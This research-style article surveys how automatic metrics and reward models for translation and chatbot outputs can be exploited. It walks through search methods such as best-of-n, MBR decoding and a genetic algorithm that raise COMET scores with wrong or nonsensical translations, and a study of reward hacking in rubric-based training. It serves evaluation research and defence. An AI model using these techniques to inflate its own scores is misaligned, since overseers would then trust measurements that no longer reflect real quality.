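# Using models to find and exploit weaknesses in automatic evaluation metrics

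## Automatic metrics, human ratings and the gap between them

An automatic metric is a program or model that scores the quality of an AI system's output without a human rater. Developers rely on metrics because human judgement is slow and expensive. They use them to compare systems, to pick the best of several outputs, and to train systems by rewarding high-scoring outputs. However, using a search procedure or training run to maximize a metric's score can produce outputs that score well but that people reject. Researchers now produce such outputs deliberately to find a metric's weaknesses.

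Machine translation has the fullest record of the gap between automatic metrics and human ratings. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from many systems, has people rate them, and measures how closely a large set of metrics agrees with the ratings.

### The main kinds of metric

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scoring task with a bad translation. A system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the paper gives this an illustrative score of 25%.

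The oldest metrics count overlap with a reference, a translation that a human made or checked. BLEU measures the share of a translation's words and word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalises translations that are too short. Against the reference "We don't speak Italian", the bad translation matches two of its four words and one of its three word pairs. A correct paraphrase, "Italian isn't a language we speak", matches three of its six words and none of its five pairs, so the bad translation scores the same on single words and higher on pairs. chrF counts matching character sequences instead, so the right word with a different ending still earns partial credit. BERTScore relaxes the matching further by comparing embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words in context.

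Trained metrics learn from past human ratings. COMET predicts the score a person would give from the source, the translation and the reference, while BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and learns from ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023. Such a metric can score the Italian paraphrase fairly because its training data contain many good translations that share few words with the reference. It can also learn to reward any other feature that happened to accompany high ratings in those years.

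Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a reference, so they can be used on new text that has none. For example, COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, scores the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" by comparing it only with the source, "Non parliamo italiano".

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) built TransRubric to evaluate its own translation models. It prompts a language model to check a translation against a rubric, list each error with its type and severity, and return a score from 0 to 100. For the Italian example, such a judge might list "I" and "Spanish" as errors and return a score near 25. The line between AI judges and QE is blurry, since most AI judges of translation work without a reference. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues get small open models to produce a score,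 marked errors and a corrected translation in a single pass.

Developers use reward models to train chatbots. Raters see two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of a news article, and choose one. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

### Are reward models a different thing?

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are mostly the same thing under different names. Both take generated content and return a score for how good it is, and both are meant to agree with human preferences. They differ largely in how they are used, since metrics monitor a model while reward models help to improve it. Metrics also tend to cover one task, whereas a reward model has to cover many.

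If that is right, researchers in the two fields ought to read each other's work, but Gehrmann's citation analysis suggests that they don't. It covered up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, and fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. The method is crude, since it assigns a cited paper to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in its title or abstract, but the gap is wide. For example, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cites none of the earlier work on training text generators by reinforcement learning.

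Two small experiments support the claim that the separation has drawbacks. Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi, a three-year-old metric with only 550 million parameters, on the hard translation items of a reward-model benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the one people preferred 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, with 59% against 77% when the source was Chinese. The second experiment tested judgments of whether a summary is attributable to its article, and a metric trained for the task beat every prompted language model, including GPT-5. Both experiments compared metrics with general language models acting as judges, so the results are weaker evidence about purpose-built reward models than the paper's framing implies.

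The argument that metrics and reward models share a problem seems stronger than the argument that they should share leaderboards. Both can reward features that merely accompany quality. Some reward models and AI judges, for example, are known to give higher scores to long answers and confident wording. But reward models also reflect one organisation's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, and Gehrmann accepts that no public benchmark can rank those policies.

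### How people rate translations

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls two protocols, MQM and ESA, the de facto gold standards at WMT. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and give it a category, such as punctuation, and a severity. A formula then converts the marks into a score, usually by subtracting 1 for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a flawless translation scores 0. In the Italian example, a rater who marked "I" as minor and "Spanish" as major would produce a score of −6.

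ESA (Error Span Annotation) keeps MQM's error marking and severities but drops its categories. After marking the errors, the rater sets a slider from 0 to 100. WMT's 2025 guidance described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". That year WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. WMT (2026) moved to a contrastive version, in which raters see several translations of the same source on one screen, mark the errors in each, and score them in steps of five points with more detailed anchors. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the procedure.

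Human ratings vary between annotators, so some of the disagreement between a metric and a rater comes from the rater. *Hy-MT3* reports a test in which ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation across annotators for a single translation averaged 15.57 points. In what amounted to choosing the better of two translations, the average annotator matched the gold standard 54.7% of the time, even though experts had produced that standard by revising the annotators' own scores.

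### Testing a metric against the ratings

Meta-evaluation compares metric scores with human ratings at two levels, and a metric can do well at one and badly at the other.

System-level evaluation tests whether a metric ranks whole systems in the same order as human raters do. Suppose raters give systems A, B and C average scores of 80, 75 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.85, 0.87 and 0.70. The metric correctly ranks A and B above C but wrongly ranks B above A, so its pairwise accuracy is two in three. WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also takes into account how statistically certain each difference is, so a metric loses little for misordering two systems that the human ratings barely separate.

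Segment-level evaluation looks at single outputs, each a sentence or, more recently, a paragraph. In 2025, WMT took every pair of translations of the same source and counted how often the metric and the raters agreed on which was better or that the two were tied. The 2026 round used Pairwise Difference Pearson, a measure from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), which correlates the differences in metric score with the differences in human score across such pairs.

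The results vary from year to year. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored highest at the system level, with an SPA of 0.849, but at the segment level it scored 0.489, below plain chrF at 0.554. By 2026 the best AI judges led at both levels. In the official figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a judge running on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 for segments and 0.924 for systems, compared with 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF and 0.426 and 0.724 for COMETKiwi. However, a judge running on the older Llama 3.3 scored below chrF at both levels.

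In 2025 the organisers included a probe, sentinel-cand, that receives only the translation, without the source or a reference, so it can't check whether the translation is faithful. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1's. A metric can evidently achieve much of the measured agreement with people by checking only whether the text looks like a good translation, and a generator could learn to produce text that looks like one.

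### Why agreement does not make a metric safe to optimise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Text generation encountered this problem early. Developers used to train generators by showing them the correct next word at each step, then evaluate them with word-overlap metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. To remove this mismatch, researchers in translation, image captioning and summarisation began training on the evaluation score itself from about 2016. According to Gehrmann's history, the generators learned to produce disfluent text that raised the overlap score. Researchers responded by mixing the old training objective back in or by writing extra rewards by hand. Metrics that compare meaning instead of words later reduced the problem considerably, so BLEURT, a WMT entrant in 2020, became a candidate reward model in 2021.

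A good correlation with quality offers limited protection. Suppose a metric's score is S = Q + E, where Q is quality and E is the metric's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between S and Q. If an output scores some distance above average, its expected quality is only ρ² times that distance above average. With ρ = 0.7, about half of the apparent gain is real. The correlation also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality, and ten translations of one sentence vary much less than translations across a whole test set.

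Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) measured this drop in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, using English–German translations with MQM ratings from WMT 2023. They computed rank correlations over all translations pooled together, then separately among the alternatives for each source, then among alternatives that contained no major error.

| Metric | All sources pooled | Alternatives for one source | Alternatives without major errors |
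|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| GEMBA-MQM (AI judge) | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

The trained metrics were good at telling an easy source with good translations from a hard source with bad ones. They were much worse at choosing between translations of the same source, which is the choice an optimiser makes. With xCOMET-XL's figures in the formula, the real share of a score gain falls from about half to about 6%. BLEU and chrF rose in the middle column, perhaps because BLEU was originally used to compare translations of the same source, but they were low in the first column and lower still in the last.

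Part of the fall is a statistical artefact. Translations without major errors sit in a narrow band of ratings, many of them tied, so noise from the raters lowers any correlation there. The 6% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic, but this doesn't help an optimiser much, because it has to work in that same narrow band. The finding is also two years old, and metric builders have responded to it. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post train a QE metric on pairs of translations to predict which is better and by how much, and it outperforms matched metrics that score one translation at a time.

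Under the algebra's assumptions, a higher score still means slightly better quality on average, so optimising the metric can be wasteful but not harmful. Exploits come from outputs to which those assumptions do not apply. Meta-evaluation samples the outputs of ordinary systems, but a search procedure keeps whatever scores highest, however odd. Gehrmann expects metrics to diverge from human preference in these rare cases. Over-optimisation curves measure how soon this happens as optimisation pressure increases.

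WMT's 2025 round produced an unplanned example of rare outputs when some systems asked for Serbian in Cyrillic wrote it in Latin script. Raters gave these translations scores close to zero. Lavie and colleagues used an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, to measure how well each metric flagged these catastrophic cases. A second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET 42% and chrF 17%. No one had optimised for wrong-script Serbian, but the automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation had let it through.

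Tuning systems to a metric also appears to lower that metric's correlation with human ratings. Some WMT entrants train on metrics or use them to choose among their own outputs, which *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned might bias its automatic ranking. When Lavie and colleagues recomputed system-level agreement using only systems unlikely to have done this, COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF, which few developers still optimise, barely moved. They attribute this to tuning, but tuning may not fully explain it, because sentinel-cand rose by even more, 0.112. Sentinel-cand is built on the same underlying language model as COMET and was also trained on WMT ratings, so tuning to COMET could have inflated its scores too. Alternatively, the smaller set of systems may just be easier for metrics of that family to evaluate.

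## Deciding what counts as an exploit

A search for outputs that raise a metric's score will find some that fool the metric and some that are better. Telling them apart requires several choices, which the researcher should make before the search starts, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever test counts the most striking outputs as exploits.

### What to settle before the search

A claimed exploit should specify the exact version of the optimised metric and list its inputs. COMET, for example, is a family of models. In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) found a reference-free version much easier to exploit than one that also takes a reference translation as input.

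Access to the metric also matters. An attacker with access only to scores, as with a commercial AI judge, has to submit outputs and compare the results. Access to the metric's weights also lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, so the search needs less trial and error. Jon and Bojar used only scores, with a genetic algorithm that edits and recombines translations. However, they let the fitness score use the human reference, because they wanted to find flaws in the metric, not improve translations. A real translation system has no reference, so it might never find some of their exploits.

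The limits on outputs determine how strange the results can get. Jon and Bojar tried several vocabularies for the edits, from words that already occurred in machine translations of the sentence to any word in an English word list, which they used to look for exploits. A wide vocabulary exposes more flaws, but many of the outputs are gibberish that no ordinary system would produce.

The search needs a baseline output to improve on. Jon and Bojar used the best-scoring of 40 machine translations of each sentence. Other researchers use a single random sample or the output of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word. A random sample is often worse than the greedy output, so real improvements on it are easier to find.

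### The two-part criterion

Jon and Bojar call an output adversarial if it meets two conditions. Let O be the optimised metric and H a held-out metric, which takes no part in the search, and let higher scores be better on both. Then the new output is an exploit if

O(new) > O(baseline) + m_O and H(new) < H(baseline) − m_H,

where m_O and m_H are margins that the researcher chooses. The table applies this to invented scores for translations of the Italian sentence "Il treno parte alle nove" ("The train leaves at nine"), with both margins set at 0.05.

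| Translation | O | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train part at nine" | 0.70 | 0.60 | Baseline |
| "The Venetian train departs at nineteen" | 0.82 | 0.41 | Exploit |
| "The train leaves at nine" | 0.84 | 0.78 | Real improvement |
| "The train parts at nine" | 0.76 | 0.58 | Too small to call |

The Venetian train gains 0.12 on O and loses 0.19 on H, so it meets both conditions. The correct translation gains on both metrics. "The train parts at nine" gains 0.06 on O but loses only 0.02 on H, which could easily be noise. If anything, that sentence is slightly better English than the baseline.

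Jon and Bojar set both margins at 0.001, which would have made that last translation an exploit. Their search raised the score from a 2020 version of COMET on 128 of 150 Czech sentences, and 57 of the 128 also lost at least 0.001 on the held-out metric, UniTE. Some of those 57 drops may be noise, but wider margins can exclude plain errors. In one example, the search turned "accusation" into "accubation", an obscure word for reclining at meals. COMET rose by only 0.02 and UniTE fell by 0.07, so a margin of 0.05 on both would have excluded this error.

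A fixed margin also means different things on different metrics, since chrF runs from 0 to 100 and most versions of COMET run roughly from 0 to 1. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* by measuring in standard deviations. They began with a loose test, in which the attacked reward model scores one response above another while a trusted "gold" scorer ranks them in the opposite order. Two similar responses sometimes passed this test by chance. Their strict test requires a response to score above the average ordinary response on the attacked model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold scorer. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the loose test and none under the strict one. Their own attack succeeded on 100% under both.

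The criterion works best when the baseline is a decent translation. For one Czech sentence about a cycling trip in Moravia, the baseline said "Moray", which is in Scotland, and the search changed this to "Christiania", an old name for Oslo. COMET rose from 0.83 to 0.95 and UniTE fell from 0.58 to 0.07, although a reader would probably find the two translations about equally wrong. The opposite case is more worrying. If the baseline is already so bad that H can't fall much further, the output fails the held-out condition however much O rises. An output that stays poor while its score rises is still an exploit, so it makes sense to also count an output if O rises by the margin and people rate the result below some fixed level.

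### When the held-out metric has the same flaw

Under this criterion, a fall in H counts as a fall in quality, and a rise in H as a sign that the improvement is real. Jon and Bojar chose UniTE as H because it was recent, correlated well with human ratings and came from a different team than COMET. They concede that its weaknesses are probably correlated with COMET's, since the two have similar architectures and training data.

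*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) gives an example of a metric favoring a mistranslation. In the Chinese source, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and says it could ship in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, if clumsily. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding generates many candidates and keeps the one that a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. With MetricX as that metric, it chose a translation that said the seller didn't have the item in stock. A human rater gave this translation 11 penalty points under MQM, against 1 for the greedy version.

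This translation counts as an exploit if the held-out metric is the largest COMETKiwi model, whose score falls from 0.83 to 0.70, but not if it is xCOMET-XXL, whose score rises from 0.999 to 1.000.

Kovacs and colleagues had people rate translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. The raters did not generally prefer translations that a single metric had chosen from 128 candidates over those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, they rated the chosen translations significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored them significantly better. Earlier work had assumed that a different metric was a safe check, but nobody had tested that assumption.

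### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for the underlying problem of developers using the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, and indirect when the metric influences how the model is trained.

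To study the direct kind, they had a translation model with 7 billion parameters, Tower-v2, produce 20 candidates for each source in the WMT 2023 test set. MBR decoding with COMET then picked one, and they compared the results with greedy decoding. These are the average scores for English to Chinese:

| Metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
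| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

Scores on COMET and most similar neural metrics improved, while scores on metrics that count overlap with the reference got clearly worse. It is impossible to tell from the averages which group is right, because a good paraphrase and a bad translation both lose points on chrF.

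Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at individual translations. They also compared greedy decoding from a 70-billion-parameter Tower model with greedy decoding from the 7-billion one, where no metric had influenced the outputs. In that comparison, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. Under MBR with COMET, this fell to about 63%, and for about 33% COMET scored the MBR output higher but chrF did not. These translations were behind the disagreement in the averages, but some disagreement is normal even without interference, so the excess is smaller than a third.

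Using BLEURT to choose the translations also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than using COMET itself. The most important comparison was with human scores on WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data. For a Tower system that used COMET in MBR decoding, COMET again rose disproportionately more than the human score, so chrF's penalty for paraphrase can't fully explain the inflation.

Indirect interference was milder. The researchers used each of three metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, and each resulting model did especially well on the metric used to select its data and on related metrics. But for English to Chinese, these models also outscored one trained on a random selection on most of the other metrics. BLEU was higher for all three models and chrF for two.

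### Choosing held-out metrics

When the target metric is neural, held-out metrics can be wrong whether they are string-based, like chrF and BLEU, or neural. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found cases of both in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used COMETKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of various sizes, and evaluated the results with other metrics.

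Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments per model. With 1,024 candidates, the smallest model's average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100, and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, understated these gains. Annotators often rated small models with 1,024 candidates higher than larger models with one, but the small models never overtook larger ones on those two metrics.

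For English-to-Icelandic translation, the overlap metrics were right. Every neural metric kept rising with the number of candidates, while chrF++ fell for all but the largest model. In one example, the COMETKiwi score rose from 0.30 for a single sample of garbled Icelandic to 0.80 for the best of 1,024 samples, which was almost entirely in Chinese.

The large human-rated gains for Japanese seem to conflict with the results of Kovacs and colleagues, who found little or no gain from selection with one metric. Different baselines probably explain part of this, since a flawed metric has more room to improve on a weaker baseline. Tan and colleagues compared against one random sample from fairly weak models. Kovacs and colleagues compared against greedy decoding from Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose output people rated above the professional references.

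Chatbot researchers now often use AI judges as the held-out metric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. One AI judge awarded points for each item on a rubric, a list of things the answer should contain. A held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked those points. The researchers counted a point as wrongly awarded only if all three models rejected it, which keeps the count conservative.

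The panel reduces the effect of any one company's model having an odd preference, but it can't correct a flaw in the rubric that all three judges read. In one medical run, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers covered more points, but they were longer, less relevant and less accurate. This suggests that a held-out judge should at least sometimes work without the instructions that defined the reward.

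A judge can also share a flaw with the model under attack because the two are related. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models and asked both people and AI judges whether the attacks had worked. On a reward model from the Llama family, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but a Llama 3 405B judge confirmed only 24%. For the two reward models outside that family, the same judge confirmed 99% and 82%, close to the human figures of 100% and 79%. With only three reward models this could be a coincidence, but a shared flaw would produce the same pattern.

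A judge's bias does little harm if one looks at changes in score and the bias is fixed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge during training, and points out that a fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The two-part criterion also cancels a fixed bias, because it subtracts the baseline from both scores. However, many known biases aren't fixed. If a judge favours long answers and the search makes answers longer, the effect of the bias grows along with the score, and the score from a held-out judge with the same bias will rise too.

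It seems best to use several metrics that work in different ways and are held out of the search. For translation, these might be a neural metric from another team, chrF and an AI judge from a different model family. If their results conflict, human raters judge the output.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a way to correct the inflated metric, called MINTADJUST. It relies on the fact that, in ordinary translations, other metrics predict COMET fairly well. For a system that used COMET to choose its outputs, the procedure is:

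1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and with chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a regression model, in their case a random forest, to predict each translation's COMET score from the other four scores.
3. Score the translations under evaluation with the same four metrics.
4. Feed those scores to the regression model, and use its prediction in place of the real COMET score.

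Suppose COMET gives a translation 0.90, but it usually gives about 0.86 to ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics. MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings, then returns about 0.86.

The researchers tested MINTADJUST on WMT's 2024 data, where a Tower system that used COMET in MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics but not human judges. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, the system-level agreement with human rankings, on all pairs of systems that included Tower. MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. When they paired Tower with only its strongest competitors, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MINTADJUST scored 0.6846 and COMET scored 0.6775.

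The first difference is negligible and the second is small. These are averages, and the correction's effect varied widely by language pair. It raised agreement from 0.548 to 0.602 for English to Japanese but lowered it from 0.814 to 0.715 for English to Ukrainian. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from many systems reached 0.866 overall, a more useful gain. But the researchers found it by comparing variants on the same test data, so it may do less well elsewhere. Switching to another single metric did not help, since xCOMET and MetricX did slightly worse than the inflated COMET.

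MINTADJUST has more basic limits as a tool for finding exploits. The user has to know which metric interfered and needs translations not influenced by that metric. Three of MINTADJUST's four inputs are neural metrics related to COMET, so they are partly inflated too. Its random forest predicts by averaging over training examples, so it has little relevant data when an output is unlike ordinary translations.

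### Checking an exploit with people

Human judgement is therefore the final test of an exploit, though a careless check can also mislead. Raters should not know which output the search produced. Bukharin and colleagues gave four annotators every pair of responses without telling them which attack method produced each one. Outputs should appear in random order, and raters need the source and enough context to judge the output, because an error like the mistranslation about the seller's stock reads perfectly well on its own.

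The set should also contain unoptimised outputs, both the baseline for each source and other ordinary translations. If every item is an attack, raters soon learn to expect errors and find them. The ordinary outputs also show how often raters reject a normal translation, and exploits have to be rejected more often than that. Kovacs and colleagues had the same rater score all the translations of a source, so a strict rater was equally strict with each. But they used only one rater per translation, and acknowledge that several would be better. If raters' scores for the same translation have a standard deviation of, say, 16 points out of 100, averaging four independent raters reduces it to 8, which is still too much to confirm a difference of a few points.

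It helps to show raters some outputs that the held-out metric passed as real improvements. Bukharin and colleagues note that their search can miss an exploit if all the reward models make the same mistake. Raters who see only outputs on which the metrics disagree will miss these exploits too.

The researcher should write down the rule for confirming an exploit before anyone sees a rating. The rule might require all four raters to prefer the baseline, or an average rating at least 15 points below it. It should also specify how many outputs go to the raters and how to handle ties. If raters have to choose between two equally good outputs, a rule requiring all four to pick the baseline would wrongly confirm an exploit about 6% of the time, and a rule requiring at least three would do so about 31% of the time.

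## Searching by selecting and editing outputs

The simplest searches for exploits do not change the generator's weights. Some select among outputs that the generator has already produced, while others edit those outputs or the instructions used to produce them. Most need nothing from the metric except its scores.

### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the generator produces n outputs for one input, and the search keeps the one that the metric scores highest. The metric does not influence what the generator writes. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends on how often the generator produces it and on n. If one output in 500 contains the exploit, a search over 20 outputs has about a 4% chance of including it, and a search over 1,024 has about an 87% chance.

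The Icelandic example from Tan and colleagues, in which the winning translation was almost entirely in Chinese, fits this pattern. The best of 64 samples scored only 0.36 on COMETKiwi. The best of 256 scored 0.41 and had a passage of Chinese in the middle of garbled Icelandic. The Chinese translation was the best of 1,024 samples and scored far higher. It is a fairly accurate translation of the English source, but COMETKiwi has no input that specifies the target language, a flaw that a search stopping at 64 samples would have missed.

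### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Best-of-n works directly with QE metrics, but many metrics also need a reference. MBR decoding gets around this by using the generator's other outputs as substitute references. Let C be the set of candidates, S the set of substitute references, and u(h, s) the metric's score for candidate h when s is the reference. MBR selects

y* = argmax over h in C of (1/|S|) Σ u(h, s), where the sum runs over every s in S.

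Most researchers use the same outputs for C and S. The idea is that a candidate similar to most of the generator's outputs is probably also similar to a correct translation.

Here is an invented example with three translations of "Il treno parte alle nove" ("The train leaves at nine") and a metric that is almost insensitive to numbers. The table leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to all three.

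| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at nine" | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| B: "At nine the train departs" | 0.70 | – | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| C: "The train departs at five" | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 0.825 |

C wins even though it gives the wrong time, because it shares its word order with A and its verb with B. If the metric subtracted 0.15 from both comparisons with C because of the wrong number, A would win with 0.70, and B and C would each score 0.675.

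MBR is more expensive than best-of-n, since 100 candidates need around 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 scores.

### How MBR exposed a weakness in COMET

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used this kind of selection to look for weaknesses in a 2020 and a 2021 version of COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich trained translation models between German and English, sampled 100 translations of each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction, and compared the translations selected using COMET with those selected using chrF++.

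The translations selected using COMET sometimes had wrong numbers or names, even though most of the 100 samples had the right ones. In one example, the selected translation said a musician called Green left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In another, the Algerian president's name changed from Tebboune to "Tebboene".

To measure how common this was, they wrote a script that extracted the numbers from each source and translation and computed an F1 score for the overlap. For people's names, they compared the translation with the human reference instead of the source. The table gives these scores as percentages. Beam search, the usual decoding method at the time, looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability and uses no metric.

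| How the translation was chosen | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with 2020 COMET | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with 2021 COMET | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained 2020 COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

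The script also flagged legitimate changes, such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00", so the researchers checked the flagged numbers by hand. Real errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. Beam search made the fewest mistakes overall, which may be why the weakness had attracted little attention. COMET was trained on ratings of ordinary system outputs, which seldom contain such errors.

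These errors could still have come from MBR itself, because COMET was not designed to use flawed machine translations as references. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail in a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell, with the same 100 samples as references. For numbers, they added, deleted or replaced one digit, or replaced the whole number. They made equivalent changes to names and, for comparison, to random nouns. The average drop was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. When they altered a beam-search output instead and used two human translations as references, the drops were larger (0.068, 0.123 and 0.360) but in the same order, so poor references can't be the whole explanation.

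Replacing a single digit reduced the score by 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German, while replacing one correct human translation with another raised or lowered it by 0.111 on average. So a candidate with the wrong year can win because COMET scores its wording slightly higher.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with WMT's 2021 evaluation, in which COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. A tiny penalty is enough to rank two otherwise identical translations correctly, but real candidates differ in many ways at once, and the other differences outweigh the penalty.

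### Why retraining did not fully remove the weakness

COMET's weakness might have come from seeing too few wrong numbers and names in training, so Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with deliberate errors in numbers or names to the original 640,000 training examples. They gave each of these the original human score minus a penalty, and trained three models with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a standardised scale.

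The largest penalty worked best. It made the model more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same changes in nouns, and it barely affected the model's agreement with human rankings of systems. But the model was still much less sensitive to a replaced digit than to a replaced letter in a noun. Its MBR choices improved on all four measures (last row of the table), but either BLEU or chrF++ still did better on each. Training on even more damaged examples didn't help.

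Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-R, the pretrained language model inside COMET, causes the problem. If XLM-R represents 1970 and 1980 almost identically, COMET has little information to tell them apart, and brief further training may not separate them. They did not test this directly. They also studied only one family of metrics and one pair of languages, so their error rates are weak evidence about current metrics. The method can be used with any metric that can score one output against another.

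### Evolving translations with a genetic algorithm

A search that edits outputs can reach text that the generator would almost never write. The genetic algorithm of Jon and Bojar works on one source sentence at a time:

1. Produce 40 translations, 20 from beam search and 20 random samples. Copy each one 50 times to make a population of 2,000.
2. Score every translation in the population with the optimised metric.
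3. Hold a tournament for each translation by comparing it with two others chosen at random. The highest-scoring of the three becomes a parent, so good translations tend to become parents several times.
4. Pair up the parents. With a probability of 10%, cut both at the same position and swap their endings. This is crossover.
5. Mutate the results by replacing an occasional word with a random one from the permitted vocabulary. Empty slots between the words let the algorithm insert and delete words too, at a tenth of the rate.
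6. Go back to step 2 with the new population, and stop after 300 generations.

For example, crossover could cut "The train part at nine" and "This train leaves at ten" after the second word, producing "The train leaves at ten" and "This train part at nine". Neither is fully correct, but a later crossover could combine "The train leaves" with "at nine". The algorithm doesn't need any information about which parts are good, because it selects translations by their metric scores. It therefore also keeps nonsense if the metric gives it high scores.

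Jon and Bojar ran this search on their 150 Czech sentences, using a large English word list as the vocabulary and UniTE as the held-out metric. The table shows how many sentences met the first part of their criterion and how many met both parts.

| Optimised metric | Score improved | Score improved and UniTE fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET without a reference | 148 | 142 |
| COMET with a reference | 128 | 57 |
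| BLEU | 150 | 113 |

One of the Czech sentences means that a chef killed a model. The best original translation was "Model was killed by chef." When the search targeted reference-free COMET, it turned this into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". The COMET score rose from 0.28 to 0.64, while UniTE fell from 0.70 to −1.22. Many other results also had rare words, irrelevant names and missing punctuation. Jon and Bojar suggest that reference-free COMET may reward length or specific detail, whether or not the source contains that detail.

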